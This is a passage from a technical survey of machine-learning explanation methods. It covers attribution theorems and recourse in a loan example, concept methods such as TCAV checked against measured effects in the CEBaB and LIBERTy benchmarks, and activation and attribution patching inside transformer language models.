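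The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that readers are wrong half the time about the models lenders use. An applicant who knew that the score was linear could divide −100 by 8 and correctly infer a deduction of 12.5 per payment. That inference depends on knowing the shape of the model, which users rarely know for a neural network.

Bilodeau and colleagues also note that researchers have observed many failures of explanation methods. The theorem may explain some of these failures, but it can't show how many.

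The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete, or to some newer methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that its own method for language models is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing that the method computes, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. But falling outside the theorem doesn't show that a method works, since random scores aren't complete either.

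### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task first and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. For the loan, the task might be to find every reversal with up to eight fewer missed payments and up to 10 thousand more income. Running the formula on all 9 × 11 = 99 whole-number combinations shows that 79 lead to approval. The results also show the flat stretch, because at an income of 40, removing missed payments changes nothing until the fourth is removed.

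Many features have too many combinations to try them all, so one has to sample. Thousands of runs take little compute for a small credit model but a lot for a large network. This approach also requires access to the model, which the lender has but the applicant usually doesn't.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for lacking clear suggestions about what to do next. This is partly unfair, because Bilodeau and colleagues do give advice about running the model, but they don't offer a better set of scores. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

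### Were contributions meant for this?

Defenders of contributions can reply that the theorem is no objection to them, because nobody designed them to predict the effects of changes. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes the method as a fair way to distribute a "payout" among the features. On this view, contributions correctly explain the level of a prediction, which is a separate question from how the prediction would change.

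The reply is right about the mathematics. The contribution of −100 is correct under all three deduction rules, and it is useful to an applicant who wants to contest the decision. If all eight entries are errors, correcting them raises the score by exactly 100, to 680. In a model with separate terms, a contribution predicts the effect of moving the feature all the way to its baseline value, but not the effect of moving it only part of the way.

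According to this reply, the responsibility lies with whoever presents the scores. Sarpong and Commey hold that every method of this kind defines importance through its own choices, and that trustworthy use requires reporting those choices with the ranking. But reporting them protects applicants only if they understand what the choices rule out.

### How people read the scores

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people without training in machine learning read explanations of a credit decision. They trained a small neural network on six features from real credit data and presented its output as a score for a higher credit-card limit. Nine interviewees then saw SHAP contributions, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed.

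All nine correctly read from the contributions which features mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt. But four also took the sign and size of a contribution to show what changing the feature would do, and three treated the contributions as advice. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". In the loan example, the same reasoning would lead the applicant to focus on the missed payments, but removing one, two or three of them would achieve nothing.

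The opposite confusion was at least as common. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the counterfactual mattered most for the original score. All nine tried to rank the features by the slope or shape of their curves, and one argued that the on-time payment rate had "the steepest curve so it affected the current result the most". In the loan example, someone who made either mistake would see the advice to earn 5 thousand more and conclude that low income was the main reason for the refusal.

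Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help. Participants tended to pick the one they found most intuitive and use it for every question. When the explanations seemed to agree, some thought this confirmed their misreading.

Nine interviews are too few to show how widespread these errors are, and the interviewers asked directly about changes that the contributions couldn't reveal, which may have encouraged guesses. Xuan and colleagues therefore ran an online study with 316 people in which every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation". The group that saw only contributions, with a brief note on what they communicate, answered 67.6 per cent of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7 per cent of the unanswerable ones. People who saw only response curves recognised 16.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

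The figure of 28.7 per cent covers more than the confusion of contributions with advice, since some of the unanswerable questions asked whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. It still counts against relying on a short note to prevent misreadings. Two versions of a chatbot did better:

| Help received before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, contributions | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
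|---|---|---|
| Brief note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained why a question had no answer | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants had no access to the chatbot during the test, so the gains reflect what they had learned. Even those who had used the better version missed about a third of the unanswerable questions. Users' questions to the chatbots also suggest that people want to know what would change the score. Among people who saw contributions, the most common request that the explanation couldn't satisfy was for an action that would improve the score.

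### Advice and robustness

One could design attribution scores to give people advice, but Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that such scores cannot, in general, be robust. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a change that works whenever one is within the person's reach. Only the direction counts, and if several changes work, the scores may point towards any of them. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the input, so that very similar people get similar advice.

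Their theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's output before and after the change, except goals that are always or never met. For every such goal there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this one doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it also applies to slopes and counterfactuals.

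One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. The website accepts the picture if x² is at least 2,500, meaning a difference of at least 50 in either direction. Suppose the user can lighten or darken the background by at most 60.

At x = 40, the user has to lighten the background, because darkening it enough would take a change of 90. At x = −40, the user has to darken it. The advice is therefore positive at x = 40 and negative at x = −40. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction. Yet at every point between −40 and 40, some change within reach works, and at x = 0 either direction works.

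The gradient of x² is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, so it fails as an explanation exactly at that point. Fokkema and colleagues show a rejected photograph for which gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP all produced flat heatmaps, although a darker background would have made the photograph acceptable.

Counterfactuals are recourse sensitive by construction, so they cannot also be robust. In the loan example, suppose that removing one missed payment takes as much effort as earning 2 thousand more. An applicant with 7 missed payments needs to either remove three of them, which takes as much effort as earning 6 thousand more, or earn 5 thousand more, so the best advice is to earn more. An applicant with 6 missed payments needs to remove only two, which takes as much effort as earning 4 thousand more, so the best advice is to remove them. One missed payment changes the advice entirely,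 even though both applicants have the same income and score 580.

Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the closest counterfactual is unique and changes continuously with the input if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that everything on the straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Linear models meet this condition, but the loan model doesn't. It approves an applicant with 8 missed payments and an income of 45, and one with 4 missed payments and an income of 35, but it refuses the applicant halfway between them, with 6 missed payments and an income of 40.

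Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness to keep recourse, because advice that doesn't work fails at its main purpose. They also suggest offering each applicant several options. The applicant with 7 missed payments would then be told "remove three or earn 5 thousand more", and the one with 6 would be told "remove two or earn 5 thousand more". The advice would no longer change abruptly between them, and each could choose the easier option.

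### Whether the advice works

Advice also has to specify the right amount of change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports a test in which language models explained refused requests. The experimenters made exactly the changes each explanation proposed and reran the decision rule. When 13 models addressed the person who made the request, their advice reversed the decision in 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, depending on the model. Some change to the features cited as reasons would have reversed it in 37 to 95 per cent. The models often named a feature that could help but recommended the wrong change to it, as if telling our applicant to clear only one missed payment.

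Even when the experimenters gave three of the models the smallest sufficient change in advance, the models' written advice worked in only 30 to 69 per cent of explanations. Running the model on the proposed change, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, would catch such errors before the applicant acted on them.

Advice that was correct when given can fail if many applicants follow it and the lender then refits its model to the new data. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses this problem. Suppose applicants raise their stated income by taking on short-term work that ends once they have the loan. Income then predicts repayment less well, the refitted model gives it less weight, and an applicant who earned the extra 5 thousand may be refused again. The paper finds that this can happen when applicants act on features that don't cause the outcome, and recommends advising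 changes only to features that do. The contribution of −20 and the slope of 2 don't show whether a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay.

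## Concepts in text and images: explanations checked against measured effects

The loan model's features, such as income, mean something to an applicant, but individual pixels and words usually mean little on their own. People would rather know whether stripes led a model to label a picture "zebra", or whether good service led it to predict five stars for a review. Researchers call such properties concepts. A network has no input field for stripes, so to explain their effect we have to find the concept inside the network or change it in the picture.

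### TCAV: the slope along a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for concepts inside the network. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), has four steps. For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", they are:

1. **Collect examples.** The analyst gathers pictures of striped things and random pictures for comparison. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures.
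2. **Find a direction.** In a chosen layer of the network, each picture produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The concept direction v is the vector of length 1 that points from the boundary straight into the striped side.
3. **Take the slope.** For each zebra picture, the analyst calculates how fast the zebra logit h changes as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h · v.
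4. **Count the positive signs.** The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, 1) for one picture, S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. If it is (−2, 1) for another, S = −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4. If 80 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.8.

TCAV is therefore a slope measure, but its slopes are taken with respect to values inside the network instead of input features. The final count discards the size of the slopes, so a slope of 0.001 on every picture gives the same score of 1 as a slope of 10.

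Even a random collection of pictures yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures for comparison. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against accidental directions, but a concept can still pass even if its slopes, though consistent, are negligible.

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour had nothing to do with the answer, and the network classified every test picture correctly. Its activations still encoded colour, and TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. The slopes for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV couldn't show this because it counts only the signs of the slopes.

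### The level counterpart

Schrouff and colleagues propose a contribution for concepts, which they call integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). It applies the idea of integrated gradients to a concept direction. If a is the list of activations for the picture and a′ the list for a baseline, then

ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα.

Like integrated gradients, this multiplies a distance from the baseline by an average slope, but along the concept direction, so it also handles saturation.

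Unlike integrated gradients, the method isn't complete, meaning that the contributions need not add up to the change in output. For example, if h = 2a₁ + a₂ and a picture has activations (3, 1) against a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises by 7. Along v = (0.6, 0.8), the distance is 2.6 and the slope is 2, so the concept contributes 5.2. A second concept with direction (1, 0) has a distance of 3 and a slope of 2, so it contributes 6. The total is 11.2, more than the whole rise, because the two directions overlap and the shared part is counted twice. If the second direction were at right angles to v, its contribution would be 1.8 and the total would be exactly 7. Real concepts often overlap, as in Kim and colleagues' example of brown hair and black hair.

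The baseline can be a black picture, but Schrouff and colleagues also suggest one made for the concept. Starting from the picture's activations, they subtract some amount λ of the concept direction, so that a′ = a − λv. The distance along v is then λ, and the formula reduces to

ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv).

With this baseline, the contribution is the measured effect of an intervention on the layer, so it requires no integral and is correct even if the function is nonlinear between the baseline and the original activations. We may still learn little about real pictures from it, because there may be no picture that produces the activations a − λv.

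In the experiment with coloured bars, ICS improved on TCAV by not giving significant scores to colour. But ICS differs from TCAV in two ways, since it accumulates slopes and also averages their sizes instead of counting signs. The slopes for colour were small to begin with, so averaging the slopes without accumulating them might also have reduced the problem.

### Dogs with the caption "cat"

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, constructed a case in which even the sign of the slope seems wrong. They trained AlexNet, an image network, on pictures of cats and dogs with the correct animal's name written on each, so no dog was captioned "cat". To represent the caption as a concept, they scrambled the pixels of pictures to remove the animal, then wrote the word on top.

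They then tested the network on all four combinations of animal and caption, and calculated the slope of "dog" along the direction for the caption "cat". The slope was positive on every sample, which would usually be taken to mean that writing "cat" on a picture makes the network more likely to answer "dog".

The training data alone don't refute this reading, because the network could have ignored the captions. But Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also trained a detector for the caption and compared its output with the network's answer. The rule "if the answer is dog, the caption is not cat" scored 0.96, where 0.5 would mean no relationship. Half of the test pictures carried the wrong caption, so this score is hard to explain unless the captions influenced the answers. The evidence is indirect, because the score is based on the detector's output rather than the actual captions.

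The slope may mislead even if it is correct, because writing a word on a picture is a large change, over which the "dog" output could rise at first and then fall.

The direction may also be wrong. A classifier's direction is the one that best separates two groups, which need not be the direction in which the activations move when the concept is added. Suppose that a layer has two units,

a₁ = c + n and a₂ = n,

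where c is 1 if the caption "cat" is present and 0 otherwise, and n is some other property, such as brightness, that varies between pictures. The difference a₁ − a₂ reveals the caption perfectly, so the classifier learns the direction v = (1, −1)/√2. Now let the "dog" logit be −a₁ − 2a₂. Adding the caption raises a₁ by 1 and lowers the logit by 1. But the slope along v is (−1 + 2)/√2, or about 0.71, on every picture. This network is linear, so its slopes are exact at any distance, and the sign is still wrong.

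Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili obtained similar results when they replaced the linear classifier with a non-linear one. This makes the straight boundary a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out the direction, because a non-linear classifier would also rely on a₁ − a₂ in the example with two units. The choice of comparison pictures also matters. If the comparison pictures had no captions, the direction would partly represent the presence of text, and every training picture of a dog contained text.

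Another possibility is that the slope was also positive for "cat", and steeper than for "dog". If Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili differentiated a logit, as TCAV does, the "dog" logit could rise while the probability of "dog" fell. The slope of the difference between the two logits would show whether this happened.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a TCAV score can't replace a measurement of the effect of adding the concept. To measure that effect directly, one can write "cat" on a picture of a dog and compare the network's outputs before and after.

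### CEBaB: measuring the effect of a concept

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, made such comparisons possible for text. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them so that one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. Each aspect could be positive, negative or absent from the review. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for its aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

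One simplified example is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has a rating of 4. Changing "excellent" lobster to "terrible" lowers the rating to 2, while changing the "rude" waiter to "friendly" raises it to 5.

The quantity of interest is the individual causal concept effect. Let u be the visit that led to a review, x the review, and N the model, which returns a probability for each star rating. The effect of changing concept C from c to c′ is

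E[ N(x) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − N(x with C = c).

The "do" means that the concept is changed to c′ for the same visit u, rather than found to be c′ in other visits. In practice, one subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the rewritten one. Suppose a model gives the original lobster review probabilities of (0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for one to five stars, and gives the version with terrible lobster (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0). The effect of the food is then (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.6, −0.2).

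An explanation method has to predict this list of numbers without seeing the rewritten review. Abraham and colleagues measure its error in three ways:

- **Direction.** The cosine distance is 0 if the predicted and measured effects point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.
- **Size.** This is the difference between the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors.
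- **Both.** This is the ordinary distance between the two vectors.

A method that predicted half of every number in the lobster example would have a direction error of 0 and an error of 0.44 on the other two measures.

### How the methods did

Abraham and colleagues tested seven methods, including a simple baseline, and compared them with random guesses. The errors below are for BERT, a language model from 2018 that they trained to predict the five star ratings.

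| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Approximate counterfactual (baseline) | Runs the model on a different review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each value of the aspect | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model to the aspect labels, then changes one label | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
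| TCAV | Takes the slope along the concept direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Calculates Shapley values for the concept directions | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | Retrains the language model to lose the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The slope method predicted the direction of the effect no better than random guessing. The same was true for the three other models tested and for versions of the task with two or three ratings, where its direction error was between 0.99 and 1.02. The baseline, which only looks up a similar review, predicted both direction and size much better.

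TCAV's combined error of 0.82 is fairly low, probably because TCAV predicts almost no change. If a method always predicted zero, its size error and combined error would both equal the average size of the measured effects. TCAV comes close to this pattern, with a size error of 0.78 and a combined error of 0.82. A slope also has no natural step size, so it can't be used to work out how much the output changes when praise becomes criticism.

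The test was harder for TCAV than for the baseline. The baseline and S-Learner use the value that the aspect changes to, while TCAV doesn't. For a review that doesn't mention the food, TCAV predicts the same effect whether the rewriter adds praise or a complaint. Its direction also separated reviews that mention the food from reviews that don't, so a step along it represents more discussion of the food, not better food. Even exact slopes along this direction could fail to predict the change in rating. Abraham and colleagues also adapted TCAV to use the slope for each review instead of the count of signs over a class.

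These handicaps don't explain everything. INLP also finds the concept with linear classifiers and doesn't use the new value of the aspect, yet it had the lowest direction error for BERT. It removes the concept from the activations and compares the outputs, so it measures the effect of a large intervention instead of a slope. But its direction error for GPT-2, another language model, was 1.00, so removal isn't reliable in general.

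The problem is not limited to slopes. ConceptSHAP, which assigns contributions using concept directions learned in the same way as TCAV's, did even worse at predicting the direction of the measured effects. CEBaB is therefore strong evidence against using TCAV, in this form, to predict a concept's effect, but weaker evidence about whether the slope or the learned concept direction causes the failure.

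### What the rewritten reviews hold fixed

In 99 per cent of the rewriters' edits, at least three of the five labellers gave the targeted aspect the intended value. The pairs used to measure effects come from the same original review and differ in the label of only one aspect.

The rewrites do not hold the rest of the wording fixed. Abraham and colleagues measured the share of characters changed in each rewrite and found peaks at about 28 and 77 per cent, so many rewrites replaced most of the text. In one pair, the original calls the place "a HOTEL restaurant" and the rewrite calls it "an extremely loud restaurant". The label for noise changed as intended, but the remark about the hotel also disappeared, which may have affected the model's output.

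The measured effect also depends somewhat on who rewrote the text. For 176 combinations of review and goal, two people independently rewrote the review to meet the goal. The overall ratings of the two versions usually differed by no more than one star.

BERT's ratings can be compared with people's ratings of the same texts. Changing a review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and the human ratings by 1.84. The same change for service raised BERT's rating by 1.42 stars and the human ratings by only 0.98. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, but BERT's effect for service is about 45% larger than the human one. These effects measure how changing a review's text changes the rating that a reader or model gives it. Finding out how better service would change a restaurant's reviews would take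 a different experiment, because a diner with a friendlier waiter might also have enjoyed the food more.

### Rewrites from a known causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) include such knock-on effects. They write equations for how the concepts in a text depend on one another, and GPT-4o, a language model, turns the resulting values into a text of about 300 words. To make a rewrite, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and generate the text again with the same random noise, narrative template and author's background.

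One of their three data sets consists of interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence. For an African American nurse, the equation for the department amounts to

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 + noise,

rounded to a whole number, where gender is 1 for men and 0 for women. If the noise is 0.8, a man gets 1.7, which rounds to 2 and stands for psychiatry. A woman with the same noise gets 1.2, which rounds to 1 and stands for intensive care. Changing the gender therefore also changes the department, as it does in one of their published examples, and the measured effect of gender includes the effect of the move. An editor working by the rules of CEBaB would have left the nurse in psychiatry.

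This choice affects which explanations look good. Earlier work on CEBaB got the best predictions by asking a language model to rewrite the text. On LIBERTy, this approach had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method, which looks for real examples that a network trained on the task represents similarly. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts, and the one used for the rewrites was not quite the best, but the difference was too small to explain the gap.

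The change in a model's output after a human edit is a real effect of that edit, so Toker and colleagues go too far when they conclude that human rewrites test how well a method imitates human editing and not whether it captures causal effects. Human rewrites measure the effect of a concept with the other concepts held fixed, while LIBERTy also includes the effects that occur because changing one concept changes others. A lawyer who asks whether a model treats women differently may need either measure, depending on whether differences in department count as part of the unfairness.

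LIBERTy's rewrites are not perfect either. Annotators found the intended concept values in 98 per cent of cases for the interviews but only 85 per cent for a set of job applications. The equations are also invented, but this matters little for testing explanations of a model, because an explanation should describe the model correctly even if the model has learned something false about the world.

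The newer benchmark uses TCAV's directions only as input to ConceptSHAP, so it doesn't retest TCAV's slopes. In two published examples, ConceptSHAP's three highest-ranked concepts included only one of the three with the largest measured effects.

The measured effects are informative even without an explanation to test. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which had no training on these tasks, responded less to race, gender and age, probably because their developers had trained them to. Their figures support this for job applications, but in the interviews, race affected GPT-4o's predictions more than those of any of the other four models.

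Language models can also explain their answers in words, and researchers can judge those explanations by the same standard. *Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a model's explanations as faithful to the extent that the concepts they mention most often are the ones with the largest measured effects on its answers.

### Gradual changes to images

CEBaB and LIBERTy compare a text before and after a change, but images can also be changed in intermediate steps. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, WACV 2026) proposes changing a property of an image gradually and recording the classifier's output at every step. An image-editing model makes the changes from written instructions, and a setting controls how strongly it applies them. Raising this setting gradually turns a light-furred dog into a dark-furred one.

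From the outputs they estimate the slope at each step and average its absolute size:

score = (1/n) × Σ |slope at step i|.

Absolute values matter when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose hair turns from brown to grey to white. A classifier might predict a higher age for grey hair but a lower one for white, which is fashionable among the young. If the probability of "old" goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back to 0.2, comparing only the first and last pictures shows no effect, while the average absolute change is 0.4 per step.

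Noise can produce the same score as a real trend. Outputs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52 change by 0.02 per step on average, and so do outputs of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times to test whether the original pattern is systematic. Even a very small effect can pass this test, as a score of 0.00006 for background brightness did in one case.

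One test of the method used three classifiers of cats and dogs. The first was trained on ordinary pictures, the second only on dark cats and light dogs, and the third only on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of one light-furred dog reversed the answers of the two biased classifiers but not of the unbiased one. The method's scores for that dog showed a much smaller difference between the classifiers, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Scores averaged over all test pictures of dark-furred cats separated the classifiers more clearly, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

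The method also found a known flaw in classifiers of skin lesions. In some medical collections, coloured patches appear next to harmless moles, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. For one type of network, the score was 0.0053 after training on pictures with this bias and 0.0006 after training without it. On average, adding the patch made the biased network classify the melanomas as harmless.

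Penzel and Denzler also tested how well their score and heatmap methods identify when a change of fur colour would change a classifier's answer. For the two biased classifiers, their score was right in 84 and 82 per cent of cases, while integrated gradients was right in about 64 per cent and no other heatmap method exceeded 68 per cent. The comparison favours their score, which already uses the classifier's outputs for the edited pictures and so is closer to a summary of a measurement than to a prediction. Heatmap methods aren't usually used for this task, so Penzel and Denzler had to adapt them by comparing the heatmaps before and after the edit.

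An image editor, like a person rewriting a review, may change more than the instruction asks for. Users can check the edited pictures by looking at them, and Penzel and Denzler report cases in which the editing failed. In one experiment they used no editor and instead photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. They gave the pictures to CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a description. The animal stayed the same, but its picture matched the correct name best from the side and worst from the front and back.

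## Language model components that stand in for one another

The tests in the previous section mostly changed one concept and measured the effect on the output. Changing one thing at a time seems a safe way to look for causes, but it fails when either of two causes is enough without the other. A small example is

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The features add up to 2, but the function caps the output at 1. Both slopes are 0, because the sum stays above 1 when either feature changes slightly. Setting x₁ to 0 also leaves the output at 1, and so does setting x₂ to 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

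Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign each feature a contribution of ½. Integrated gradients averages each feature's slope along the straight line from the baseline, and that slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the features can be added, and whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 while the other adds nothing. These contributions don't show that the features can stand in for each other. The function ½x₁ + ½x₂ has the same contributions at (1, 1), but removing either feature there lowers its output by ½.

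### Actual causation and responsibility

Philosophers know this problem from cases involving people. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) applies one of Judea Pearl's examples to language models. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. If we stop one soldier, the prisoner still dies, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes it seem that neither caused his death.

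Joseph Halpern and Pearl published an account of actual causation in 2005 that handles such cases. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can set other variables so that the outcome happens with the event and doesn't happen without it.
3. No smaller part of the event would be enough.

For f, we can set x₂ to 0, which makes the output equal to x₁. So x₁ = 1 is an actual cause of the output of 1, and by the same reasoning, so is x₂ = 1. The full definition also checks that the altered setting doesn't create a dependence unrelated to what really happened. Halpern's stricter 2015 version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. This rules out setting x₂ to 0, so the cause is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 together, and each is only part of it.

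Hana Chockler and Halpern added a measure of degree in 2004. A cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on that cause. For f, we have to change one, so each feature has a responsibility of ½. If a committee of eleven approves a motion unanimously, five other members would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the result, so each member's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1.

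Responsibility matches the Shapley value for f, but it isn't a share of the output. In the unanimous committee, each of the eleven members has a responsibility of 1/6, so the responsibilities add up to more than 1. Their Shapley values, measured from a vote with nobody in favour, are 1/11 each and add up to 1.

### Inside a transformer

Language models often have several parts that can do the same job. Most of these models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Every layer adds two things to it:

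- **Attention** moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads. Each head multiplies a "query" from the current position by a "key" from every position it can read, which gives each of those positions an attention score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of a third set of numbers, the "values".
- **An MLP** (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Its units are called neurons.

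After the last layer, the network rescales the residual stream, a step called layer normalisation, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every possible next token. Researchers studying these internals look for circuits, small sets of components (layers, attention heads or neurons) that together produce a behaviour.

### Three measures of a component

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain". A second prompt replaces Barcelona with Beijing. There are three common ways to measure what a component has to do with the answer "Spain".

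**Direct logit attribution** is the amount the component itself adds to the logit. We calculate it by multiplying the component's addition to the final residual stream by the numbers for "Spain" in the output table. It measures level. The residual stream is a sum, so the attributions of all components add up to the logit if we count the initial token as a component and treat the final rescaling as fixed.

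**Activation patching** is an actual replacement. We run the model on the Barcelona prompt x, replace the component's activation n(x) with its value n(x′) from the Beijing prompt, and let the rest of the network recompute. The effect on an output measure L, such as the logit, is

L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x).

**Attribution patching** estimates this effect from a slope:

(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the slope taken at n(x).

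This is gradient × input, with the Beijing prompt as the baseline.

Researchers use attribution patching to estimate the effects of components because activation patching requires a separate run for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward runs and one backward run.

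The measures can give conflicting results even in a very small network. Suppose component A adds a = 3 to the "Spain" logit on the Barcelona prompt and a = 0 on the Beijing prompt. A later component, B, adds max(0, 2 − a), so it adds nothing when a is 2 or more.

| Measure of A | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | A's own addition | 3 |
| Attribution patching | slope of 1 × change of −3 | −3 |
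| Activation patching | logit falls from 3 to 2 | −1 |

The slope is 1 because B stays off when A changes slightly. Replacing A's activation switches B on, which restores 2 of the 3 points the logit would otherwise lose. If we hold B at 0 and replace A's activation, the logit falls by the full 3.

Direct logit attribution has a different weakness. It leaves out components that affect the output only through other components. Kramár and colleagues note that a component at any position before the last has no direct effect on the next token. A neuron that recognises "Barcelona" at that word's position would score zero, even if the answer depended on it.

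### Saturated attention

Attribution patching works poorly where a softmax is saturated. Suppose an attention head has two positions to attend to, and the first scores 4.6 higher than the second. With two positions, the softmax follows the same curve that turns a logit into a probability, so the first position's weight is about 0.99 and its slope with respect to the score is about 0.01. If the second prompt makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.49. Multiplying the slope by the change of 4.6 predicts a drop of only 0.05.

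If we start from the other end, the slope overestimates the change. With no gap the slope is 0.25, so the estimate for opening a gap of 4.6 is a rise of 1.15. The weight actually rises by 0.49, from 0.5 to 0.99, and it can't exceed 1. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found similar overestimates when it compared slope estimates with real replacements on the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. For one connection, the effect levelled off as the activation was moved gradually towards its value on the other prompt.

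Kramár and colleagues correct the error in saturated attention by recomputing the softmax with the replaced query or key, then using slopes for the rest of the network. Suppose the value at the first position adds 2 to the logit at full weight and the value at the second adds nothing. If the gap between the two attention scores closes, the plain estimate of the change in the logit is about −0.09. With the softmax recomputed, the first position's weight changes by −0.49, so the corrected estimate is 2 × −0.49 = −0.98, which is exact if the rest of the network is linear. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward runs.

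### Self-repair

Component B in the small network illustrates self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for a missing one. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect in 2023, after finding that when one attention layer was removed, a later one could compensate.

Edin and colleagues list several known sources of self-repair. Some attention heads act as backups for others. Some MLP neurons normally lower the logit that an earlier component has raised, and lower it less when that component is removed. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda identified layer normalisation as another source in 2024.

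Layer normalisation can produce self-repair without any backup component. Suppose the final residual stream is (6, 8). The network divides it by its length, 10, and the logit is the first number of the result, 0.6. A component that supplied 3 of the 6 has a direct attribution of 0.3. Removing it leaves (3, 8), which has a length of about 8.5, so the logit becomes about 0.35. The logit falls by about 0.25 instead of 0.3 because the remaining 3 is divided by 8.5 instead of 10. A gap between a component's direct attribution and the effect of removing it therefore does not by itself show that the network contains a backup.

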